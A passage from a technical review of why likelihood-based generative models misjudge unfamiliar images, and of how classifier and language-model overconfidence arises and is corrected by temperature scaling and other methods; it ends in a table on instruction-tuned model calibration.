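The volume around each centre, measured as probability divided by density, is proportional to ε³(σ/ε)^LID, where LID is the local intrinsic dimension. In this example, reducing LID by one makes the volume 10⁸ times smaller. This dependence on LID also explains why the reversal occurs in only one direction. If the unfamiliar images had a higher LID than the familiar ones, a high density over their larger volume would give them substantial probability, and the model would generate them.

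The example shows that a good model could have a high density at images of house numbers, but it doesn't explain why the model would. Kamkari and colleagues attribute the location of the peak to local pixel patterns that the two kinds of image share.

To use this idea for detection, they estimate the intrinsic dimension from the trained model. For a flow, they use the singular values of its Jacobian matrix to count the latent directions in which a small step changes the image appreciably. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and collect the directions in which the network would remove it. These directions point back towards the surface, so subtracting the number of independent ones from the total number of dimensions gives the estimate. They set the cut-off for counting a direction using only training data.

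The combined rule classifies an input as unfamiliar if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its intrinsic dimension is low. The table gives the AUROC for likelihood alone and for this rule.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, combined | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
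| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The combined rule corrected the reversals without harming the case that already worked, but it remained weak at separating faces from CIFAR-10 photographs. The figures are also somewhat optimistic. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues used the pair that detected the most unfamiliar images at each rate. Choosing that pair requires examples of the unfamiliar images.

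Their dimension estimates for diffusion models also differ greatly from those of established methods, although only the ranking has to be right for detection. Bomatter and colleagues add that calculating the full Jacobian takes too much computation for modern flows trained by flow matching.

### Testing for typicality

If familiar inputs lie in the typical set, a detector should reject likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues does this for a batch of M images. Its statistic is the absolute difference between the batch's average negative log-likelihood and the average over the training images, which serves as an estimate of the model's entropy. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of this statistic across 50 random batches of the same size, drawn from held-out familiar images. The table shows the proportion of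 batches that the test rejected for Glow.

| Trained on | Batches from | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Batches of ten images were enough to detect the best-known reversals, but the test fails whenever familiar and unfamiliar images have similar average likelihoods. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. With a Glow model trained on faces, CIFAR-10 images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could have worked. A PixelCNN trained on clothing had the same problem with images of letters, and the test rejected about 1% of those batches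 at every batch size.

Two further results complicate this explanation. The model defines the typical set, so in principle the set's entropy should be estimated from the model's own samples. When Nalisnick and colleagues did this, the test for the clothing model no longer rejected any batches of letters, because the samples' likelihoods were too spread out. They also tested whether latent codes lie √d from the origin, as samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian do. With batches of 25, this test rejected only 35% of the house-number batches for the CIFAR-10 model and none of the digit batches for the clothing model. The house numbers evidently do not lie near the mode of the latent Gaussian, contrary to the simple analogy.

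Scoring each image by a single likelihood also discards much of what a model computes. Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a probabilistic circuit, which builds a distribution from sums and products of simpler ones. They compare average likelihoods at many points inside the circuit and calculate the threshold from the circuit, without held-out data. They report better detection than the typicality test on tabular data and MNIST, but like that test, their method needs a batch of inputs.

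### Checking whether the latent code looks like noise

Bomatter and colleagues test a single image by checking whether the 3,072 entries of its latent code look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, as they should for an in-distribution image. That many entries provide enough data for a statistical test. Density alone can miss a code that fails this check. For example, a code whose entries are all exactly 1 lies √3072 units from the origin, so it has about the same density as a typical Gaussian sample, even though it is clearly not random noise.

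Signal in the Noise (SITN) runs a continuous flow backwards to obtain an image's code and computes two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the distribution of the code's entries departs from a standard Gaussian. The other statistic detects patterns among the entries by dividing the standard deviation of their power spectrum by its mean. This ratio is about 1 for independent noise and higher if some frequencies dominate. SITN ranks each statistic against its values on held-out familiar images and uses the higher rank as the score. It doesn't use the likelihood. The user can limit the rate of false alarms using the same familiar images.

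The table compares its AUROC with that of likelihood and a single-image version of the typicality test, all computed from the same flows.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
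| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

Typicality only partly corrected the reversals and did slightly worse than likelihood on the other pairs. The images it ranked as most unusual were CIFAR-10's own pictures with plain backgrounds, which have some of the highest likelihoods. SITN did better on every pair except one, where all three methods were nearly perfect.

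On CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of damage, SITN had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality. It was weakest on reduced contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64), and it detected Gaussian noise less reliably than likelihood did (0.91 against 1.00).

SITN also flags some familiar photographs with large plain backgrounds. The flow fails to turn these backgrounds into noise, so they remain visible in the latent code. Bomatter and colleagues think the network's architecture is probably responsible. A perfect flow would turn familiar photographs into pure Gaussian noise, so in these cases the errors come from the model itself and not just from how people interpret its density.

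### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Another method tries to correct the likelihood by changing the entropy of the inputs. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, first added Gaussian noise to images of house numbers but not to the familiar images. Once the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.01, or less than three of the 256 brightness levels, likelihoods from Glow models trained on photographs or faces separated the house numbers from the familiar images almost perfectly.

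In practice, unfamiliar images are not labeled in advance, so Kim and Yoon use a second network, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, to set how much noise to add. The network converts each image into a list of features. The method finds the training image whose features are most similar to the new image's and computes the cosine similarity λ between the two lists. It then adds noise with standard deviation 0.4 · (1 − λ) to the new image and computes the noisy image's likelihood with the flow. Less familiar images receive more noise, which should lower their likelihood.

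Kim and Yoon also tested two simpler versions. One replaces the image with pure noise whose strength depends on λ, and the other uses λ alone as the score, without a flow. The table gives the AUROC for all three. The likelihoods come from a residual flow, which is a flow built from residual networks.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity only |
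|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

The method greatly improves on likelihood, but the similarity score does as well or better without any generative model. In the noise-only version, the flow's only information about the image is a noise level set by the other network. Its likelihood mostly measures that noise level, so the high AUROC is not evidence that the flow can recognise unfamiliar images.

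Kim and Yoon do not claim to outperform similarity alone on these datasets. To test whether the flow could add anything, they replaced λ with much less accurate simulated scores. For a flow trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.76, and combining them with the flow raised it to 0.82. The flow's ordinary likelihood, with no added noise, had already reached 0.997 on that pair. The experiments support the claim that entropy strongly affects likelihood, but the successful detection comes mainly from a network trained on more than a million other photographs.

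## The view that the models learn local detail instead of content

The fourth explanation is that most of an image's likelihood comes from how well neighbouring pixels predict one another, and little from the objects in the image. Kamkari and colleagues blame these local pixel patterns for the high density of house numbers. A model trained on photographs learns that adjacent pixels usually have similar colours. House numbers are smoother than most photographs, so they fit this pattern even better than the training images do.

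### How flows predict pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the problem to coupling layers, the building blocks of Glow and Real NVP. A coupling layer divides the values of an image into two parts. It leaves x_id unchanged and uses it to transform x_change:

y_change = (x_change + t(x_id)) · exp(s(x_id))

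A neural network computes the shift t and the log-scale s. The layer adds the sum of the values of s to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also moves the latent values away from zero, which lowers their Gaussian density. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood overall only if x_change + t is already close to zero, so −t must accurately predict the values hidden from the network.

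If the prediction errors halve, the layer can double its scale without changing the latent code. Each hidden value then adds one bit to the log-likelihood. If the layer hides half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, the gain is 1,536 bits, or 0.5 bits per dimension. That is almost half the log-likelihood gap that Nalisnick and colleagues measured between photographs and house numbers.

Real NVP hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. A flow trained only on images of clothing easily predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits. The scale factors were largest in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour, where hidden pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours.

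Kirichenko and colleagues then hid the whole top or bottom half of the image. The first layer predicted its hidden half poorly, but the second and third layers predicted theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. The network had been trained only on clothing, so it could not have worked out the top of a digit from the bottom alone. The first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer recovered it.

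Maximum likelihood does not prevent this. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density matches it on the training images and is arbitrarily high on the unfamiliar ones. The two densities have the same training loss, so the architecture and the training procedure determine which kind of solution the flow learns. Flows have the capacity to separate the datasets, since they learned to do so when trained to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of the other.

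Changing the architecture partly helped. A narrow bottleneck in the network that computes s and t makes local detail harder to copy. With it, a flow trained on clothing gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing, but a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained flows on 1,792 features from an ImageNet classifier instead of on pixels. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers detected the other datasets almost perfectly. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 features separated photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.73, and this result still depended on a classifier trained with labels.

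The analysis covers only coupling layers, but similar reasoning applies to PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from those before it. The analysis is also consistent with the reversal in constant-volume Glow, where accurate shifts still make the latent values small and their density high.

### How much of the likelihood is local

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) measured how closely a simple local score follows Glow's likelihood. They compared each pixel with the mean of the 3 × 3 block around it, used a histogram to estimate how common each difference is, and added up the log-probabilities over the image. On photographs and images of house numbers, this score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. The likelihoods from small Glow models trained only on 8 × 8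 patches had a correlation above 0.95 with those from the full model.

The choice of training data made little difference to how the models ranked images. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the varied 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. The likelihoods from every pair of models had a rank correlation above 0.96, so a model trained on house numbers ranks images in nearly the same order as a model trained on photographs.

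A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitudes give the strength of each wave, and the phases largely determine where edges and shapes appear. To separate appearance from content, Schirrmeister and colleagues also combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looked much more like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

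Convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, contribute to the problem. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them with fully connected layers, Glow fitted images of clothing much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but it detected digits better, with AUROC rising from 0.15 to 0.81.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, found the same pattern using file compression. As they averaged random noise over larger blocks, until each image was a single colour, the likelihood from a CIFAR-10 model rose steadily. They then compared likelihoods with the sizes of losslessly compressed files across 12 datasets, and found correlations stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and stronger than −0.75 for those trained on FashionMNIST. The datasets ranged from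 single colours to pure noise, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. Still, they suggest that file size alone would detect unfamiliar images about as well, or as poorly, as the likelihood.

### Subtracting a background model

If local detail dominates the likelihood, a second model that captures mainly local detail can be used to remove it. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed this idea for DNA. They trained an autoregressive model on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on how many of the bases were G or C, a general property of the sequence that says little about the class. Its AUROC was only 0.626. Their corrected score is

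log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

where p_θ is the ordinary model and p_θ₀ is the background model. Both have the same architecture, but the background model learns from training data in which random substitutions, usually of 10% to 20% of the values, have destroyed much of the content. Suppose that an input consists of an independent background x_B and content x_S. Each log-likelihood is then a sum of two parts, and if the models agree about the background, those parts cancel. This leaves

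log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S)

A low score suggests an unfamiliar input. The correction raised the AUROC to 0.755 for bacteria, and from 0.089 to 0.994 for images of digits scored by a model trained on images of clothing. Ren and colleagues used a different set of unfamiliar data to choose the background model's settings.

Schirrmeister and colleagues instead used a background model trained on 80 Million Tiny Images. This cancels the patterns common to natural images, but only if both models represent them the same way. With Glow as both models, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.939. It fell to 0.166 when PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, replaced Glow as the background model.

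They also tried scoring images without the second model. Glow produces its latent code at three scales, and the last and coarsest reflects the objects in an image more than the earlier two do. They used only the last scale's contribution to the log-likelihood as the score, which drops the local detail instead of using a second model to cancel it.

A file compressor can also serve as the background model. Serrà and colleagues define the score

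S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the length of the compressed file and both terms are in bits per dimension. A code of length L corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so this is again a likelihood ratio, except that a high score now means unfamiliar. The subtraction cancels the bits that any simple image saves. Suppose that a photograph needs 3.5 bits under the model and 6 under the compressor, and a house number needs 2.4 and 4.4. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its score is −2.0 against −2.5 for the photograph, so the corrected score ranks it as more unusual.

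### Refitting a VAE to one image

These corrections transferred poorly to VAEs. When Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) tested the ratio to a background model in *Likelihood Regret*, it separated photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.265. They suggest that a VAE's narrow latent code smooths out the background, which leaves too little contrast between the two models.

Their own score, likelihood regret, measures how much the bound on an image's likelihood rises when the encoder is refitted to that image alone:

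regret(x) = ELBO(x; refitted encoder) − ELBO(x; trained encoder)

Because the decoder stays fixed, both bounds are lower bounds on the same log p(x). Subtracting one from the other cancels that term, along with any advantage the image gains from being smooth. The difference measures how much worse the trained encoder's code is than the best available one. It should be small for familiar images, on which the encoder was trained, and larger for unfamiliar ones.

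The decoder has to stay fixed. When Xiao and colleagues refitted it as well, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.875 to 0.195, because the whole model can adapt to almost any single image. The method needs several optimisation steps per image, which took less than 0.3 seconds on average in their experiments.

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent variables, with the upper layers furthest from the pixels. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) uses this structure in the score

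ELBO(x) − ELBO_{>k}(x)

In the second bound, the encoder sets only the layers above layer k, and the model generates the lower ones from them. Log p(x) again cancels in the difference between the two bounds, which measures how much worse the description of the image becomes when the fine detail has to come from the upper layers. A smooth but unfamiliar image can have a high ordinary ELBO and still show a large difference. The hierarchy alone is not enough. According to Xiao and colleagues, an earlier VAE with a very deep hierarchy reduced the reversal only slightly and gave much worse likelihood estimates.

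### When the unfamiliar images are more complex

The corrections gave large improvements on the best-known reversal, in which models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the original results.

| Score | Model | AUROC of likelihood | AUROC of corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to model of altered images | PixelCNN++ | 0.095 | 0.931 |
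| Ratio to model of general images | Glow | 0.088 | 0.939 |
| Last scale only | Glow | 0.088 | 0.929 |
| Compressed size subtracted | Glow | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Likelihood regret | VAE | 0.193 | 0.875 |

The figure for compressed size is too favourable, because Serrà and colleagues compared house numbers with the photographs used for training. Their method also scored new CIFAR-10 photographs as somewhat unusual, with an AUROC of 0.618 where 0.5 would be correct. Schirrmeister and colleagues obtained 0.754 when they repeated the comparison properly, although they used PNG, a weaker compressor than the original.

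A correction for simplicity could do harm when the unfamiliar images are the more complex ones, since likelihood alone often detects those. On average, the score S ranks them correctly only if

extra bits under the model > extra bits under the compressor

where "extra" means compared with familiar images. Random noise shows how much depends on the model. A compressor cannot shorten it, so noise costs about 8 bits per dimension. In the tests of Xiao and colleagues, noise cost a VAE only 1.86 bits more than CIFAR-10 photographs, so the correction fails if photographs compress to less than about 6.1 bits. They evidently do, because the AUROC fell from 1 to 0.03 with PNG. For Glow the difference was 5.33 bits, and photographs would have to compress to less than 2.7 bits, which is far beyond ordinary image formats. Serrà and colleagues accordingly found that Glow still detected noise perfectly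 after the correction.

In 2026, Kim and Yoon compared several scores on the same residual flows. The last column is for a method by Osada and colleagues. It fits a mixture of Gaussians to the latent log-density and compressed size of familiar images, then flags any unusual combination of the two without subtracting anything.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Compressed size subtracted | Ratio to altered images | Mixture |
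|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.892 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.446 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.405 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.972 | 0.849 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 0.993 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.183 | 0.685 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 | 0.992 |

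The correction for simplicity fails on some of the more complex data. Subtracting the compressed size ruined a digit model's detection of clothing but hardly affected a house-number model's detection of photographs. On the second pair, however, Schirrmeister and colleagues had found that Glow's score fell from 0.983 to 0.744. The ratio to a model of altered images was even less reliable, and it also didn't fully correct the reversal on house numbers for the model trained on faces. The mixture avoided both failures on complex data but did worse than guessing at separating faces from CIFAR-10 photographs.

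A better background model can prevent the loss. With a Glow model of general images as the background, the AUROC for detecting photographs with a model of house numbers was 1.000. The general model predicts photographs much better than the house-number model does, so their extra complexity makes them score as more unfamiliar in the ratio. The background model must be trained on a collection broad enough to include images like the unfamiliar ones.

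Kim and Yoon did not test likelihood regret or hierarchical VAEs. In the original experiments, likelihood regret had no failure as severe as those in the table. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, it detected noise with an AUROC of 0.994 but reached only 0.714 for faces and 0.691 for LSUN, a dataset of scene images. Xiao and colleagues attribute these weaker results to textures that resemble those of CIFAR-10.

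Telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 is a more direct test of whether the models have learned content, because the two datasets have similar textures but show different objects. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 0.517 from likelihood alone, 0.600 from the last scale and 0.668 from the ratio to general images. Removing the local detail thus revealed only a little information about content. When they also trained the model to give general images a lower likelihood than the background model does, likelihood alone reached 0.849. However, the general images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-100 was drawn, so they closely resembled the test images.

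## The view that training pushes confidence past accuracy

Models are often overconfident even on ordinary test examples from the same source as their training data. The fifth explanation is that the training objective causes this overconfidence. Classifiers and language models learn by maximising the log-likelihood of the right answer, and they can keep raising it by becoming more confident long after accuracy has stopped improving. If this is the cause, developers can either rescale the model's probabilities after training or change the objective.

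This explanation applies to confident wrong predictions. It does little to explain why some image models assign higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on, because Nalisnick and colleagues found this throughout training, with almost no overfitting. The explanation matters most for language models, now the most widely used generative models.

### Why the loss keeps falling

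A classifier's loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the right class. With two classes, this equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the right class's logit minus the other's. The loss approaches zero as m grows but never reaches it. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles m for every example, so a network that already classifies all its training examples correctly can still reduce its loss by enlarging its weights. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, make the same point with the gradient, which is zero only when the right class has a probability of 1.

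The network makes mistakes on new examples, and larger weights increase the loss on those mistakes. Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly and 90% of test examples correctly, and the gap always has the same size.

| Gap | Confidence | Test accuracy | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 90% | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 98% | 90% | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90% | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

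The training loss falls almost to zero while the test loss more than doubles. The test loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, where the confidence is exactly 90%.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported this for a 110-layer network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth after 250 passes through the data, the test error and test loss both dropped immediately. As training continued, the test loss rose again, but the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting the log-likelihood but not the error rate, so its predicted probabilities got worse even as its classifications became more accurate.

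A 2005 study found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues later measured an expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 of 4.9% for a small network of an older design and 16.5% for a 110-layer one. In further tests, ECE rose with depth and width. It fell with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept falling well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. They do not claim to have shown what causes the overconfidence.

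Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, studied a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly, in which the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. The labels were so noisy that even a classifier using the true probabilities would be wrong 33% of the time. With the weight decay that minimised test error, the classifier was consistently overconfident. Choosing the weight decay to minimise test loss instead improved calibration but slightly increased the error.

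Their results also suggest that model size alone does not cause poor calibration. With almost no weight decay, calibration was worst when the classifier had just enough parameters to fit every training label. At that point, predictions with 75% confidence were right only half the time. Adding more parameters improved calibration.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues corrected the overconfidence with a single number. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by a temperature T before the softmax:

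p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The developer first trains the network as usual and freezes it, then computes its logits for a set of labeled examples that it has not seen. An optimiser finds the T that gives the lowest average loss on those examples, and the model uses this T for every later input. For example, if the logits for three classes are 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Logit 4 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
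|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 41.5% | 30.7% | 27.8% |

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so the model's answer and accuracy do not change. In the earlier example with a gap of 8, a temperature of about 3.6 would reduce the gap to 2.2 and the confidence to 90%.

The loss that caused the overconfidence can also correct it when used to fit a single temperature, T. Mattei and Loureiro (2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*) point out that a large network has enough parameters to overfit, whereas a single temperature is unlikely to. They prove that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so it is easy to minimise. At the best temperature, the average loss on the held-out examples equals the loss expected under the model's own probabilities.

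However, if the model makes no errors on the held-out set, the best temperature is zero, which makes every prediction certain. A held-out set that is too small can therefore increase overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 to prevent this.

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant to each. The figures are expected calibration error (ECE) in per cent.

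| Data | Network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53 | 1.26 | 25.49 |
| Birds (200 species) | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.19 | 1.85 | 21.13 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48 | 1.86 | did not converge |
| News articles | Averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 9.10 |

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, but it overfits. For CIFAR-100, it has to fit 10,100 parameters to only 5,000 held-out images. It can also change the model's top answer. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling that never does this.

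Changing the temperature T can still change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one input has logits of 1, 0 and −15 and another has 1.8, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 73% and 75% at T = 1, but 62% and 55% at T = 2. Temperature cannot reorder inputs in a density model, because the equivalent operation raises every density to the power 1/T and divides by the same constant. A flow that gives house numbers a higher density than photographs would do so at any temperature.

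### Scaling a variance, dropout samples and single images

The same idea applies to a model that predicts a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² for each value x. Multiplying every predicted variance by one number s² is the same as raising each Gaussian density to the power 1/s² and normalising it again, so s² plays the part of the temperature. The value with the highest likelihood on held-out data is

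s² = average of (x − μ)² / σ²

If the typical error is twice the predicted standard deviation, s² is 4 and every predicted range doubles in width. This corrects the spread on average but leaves the ratios between the variances unchanged. A decoder whose variance is lowest in an empty region of the latent space would still have its lowest variance there.

*Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2019) adapted temperature scaling to dropout. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different prediction on each run, and averaging these predictions partly accounts for uncertainty about the weights. Laves and colleagues ran each image through the network 25 times, divided the logits by T each time, and averaged the resulting probabilities.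 The table gives the ECE in per cent.

| Data and network | Ordinary | Dropout | Ordinary, scaled | Dropout, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.95 | 8.41 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 29.63 | 24.62 | 3.50 | 1.92 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | 30.62 | 23.98 | 6.10 | 2.89 |

Most of the improvement came from the temperature. Laves and colleagues also compared the entropy of the predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the error rate, and found a remaining gap of 5.27% on CIFAR-10. That measure is questionable because entropy and error rate should not be equal, even when a model is perfectly calibrated. With two classes, a calibrated prediction of 90% has an entropy of 0.47 on this scale but is wrong 10% of the time.

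Standard temperature scaling applies a single temperature to every image. Since networks are overconfident on average, this usually lowers the confidence of every prediction, even correct ones that were not confident enough. Joy and colleagues therefore use a VAE to predict a separate temperature for each image. They train the VAE on the classifier's internal features instead of pixels, and give each class its own Gaussian in the latent space. Images that the classifier gets wrong tend to lie far from the centre of their class. A small network takes the log-density of an image's latent code under each class's Gaussian and outputs a temperature.

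Both networks learn from held-out data. If the temperature were learned along with the classifier, it would only fall, because nearly all the training predictions would be correct.

On CIFAR-100, a single temperature reduced the ECE of a wide ResNet from 5.76% to 3.76%, and separate temperatures reduced it to 2.95%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a single temperature reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 8.92% to 7.64%, and separate temperatures reduced it to 4.51%. Separate temperatures also made confidence slightly better at picking out wrong answers, whereas a single temperature made it slightly worse. The VAE's density only has to show which familiar images are hard to classify here, although a VAE density computed from pixels is a poor guide to unfamiliar images.

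### Changing the training objective

Developers can also discourage overconfidence during training. One method subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss, so that less certain predictions are penalized less. When Laves and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, the ECE fell from 5.20% to 3.37%, a smaller improvement than they got with temperature scaling.

Another option is to replace the log-likelihood with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. It penalises a confident error far less, because the squared difference is bounded while −log p is not. In experiments by Joy and colleagues, this change reduced the uncorrected ECE of the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 2.15% to 0.92%. Applying a single temperature afterwards raised the ECE to 1.88%, so rescaling can harm a model that is already well calibrated. On Tiny-ImageNet, training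 with the Brier score reduced accuracy from 60% to 50%.

In an exact analysis, Clarté and colleagues found that choosing the weight decay for accuracy and then correcting the confidence with temperature scaling gave the lowest error of the practical methods they compared, with a calibration error of about 0.1%. This result applies to test data from the same source as the training data.

### Why next-token training calibrates language models

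A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its training objective is also the log-likelihood. Suppose that 70% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with "yes" and 30% with "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average log-likelihood is

0.7 · log q + 0.3 · log(1 − q)

The model's expected log-likelihood is highest, at −0.61, when q matches the true frequency of 0.7. It falls to −0.76 at q = 0.9 and −1.39 at q = 0.99.

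The same is true of a classifier, so the difference lies in how much each model can overfit. An image classifier usually sees its training images many times, until it classifies nearly all of them correctly. A language model trains on so much text that it sees most of it only once or a few times, and many passages can continue in several ways, so it has less opportunity to raise its confidence without being penalised.

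Mattei and Loureiro distinguish calibration on the next token from calibration on whole answers to questions. They report that language models are somewhat well calibrated in both senses after this first stage of training, but that reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning worsen it.

### How later training undoes it

Developers then usually train the model to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. Many also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose again that "yes" is right with a probability of 0.7, and that the model answers "yes" with probability q. Its average reward is

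0.7 · q + 0.3 · (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4 · q

This is highest at q = 1, so the best strategy is to always answer "yes". The model's probabilities then reflect which answer earns more rather than how likely that answer is to be right.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes two further explanations for the effect of human preferences. Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models, networks that imitate human ratings, tend to favour confident answers, correct or not. Other researchers blame "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates its probability on the preferred answer and neglects alternatives that could be right.

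To measure how much instruction tuning worsens calibration, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They also tested the tuned models with and without the chat format, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The table shows the ECE, calculated from the probabilities of all four options.

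| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

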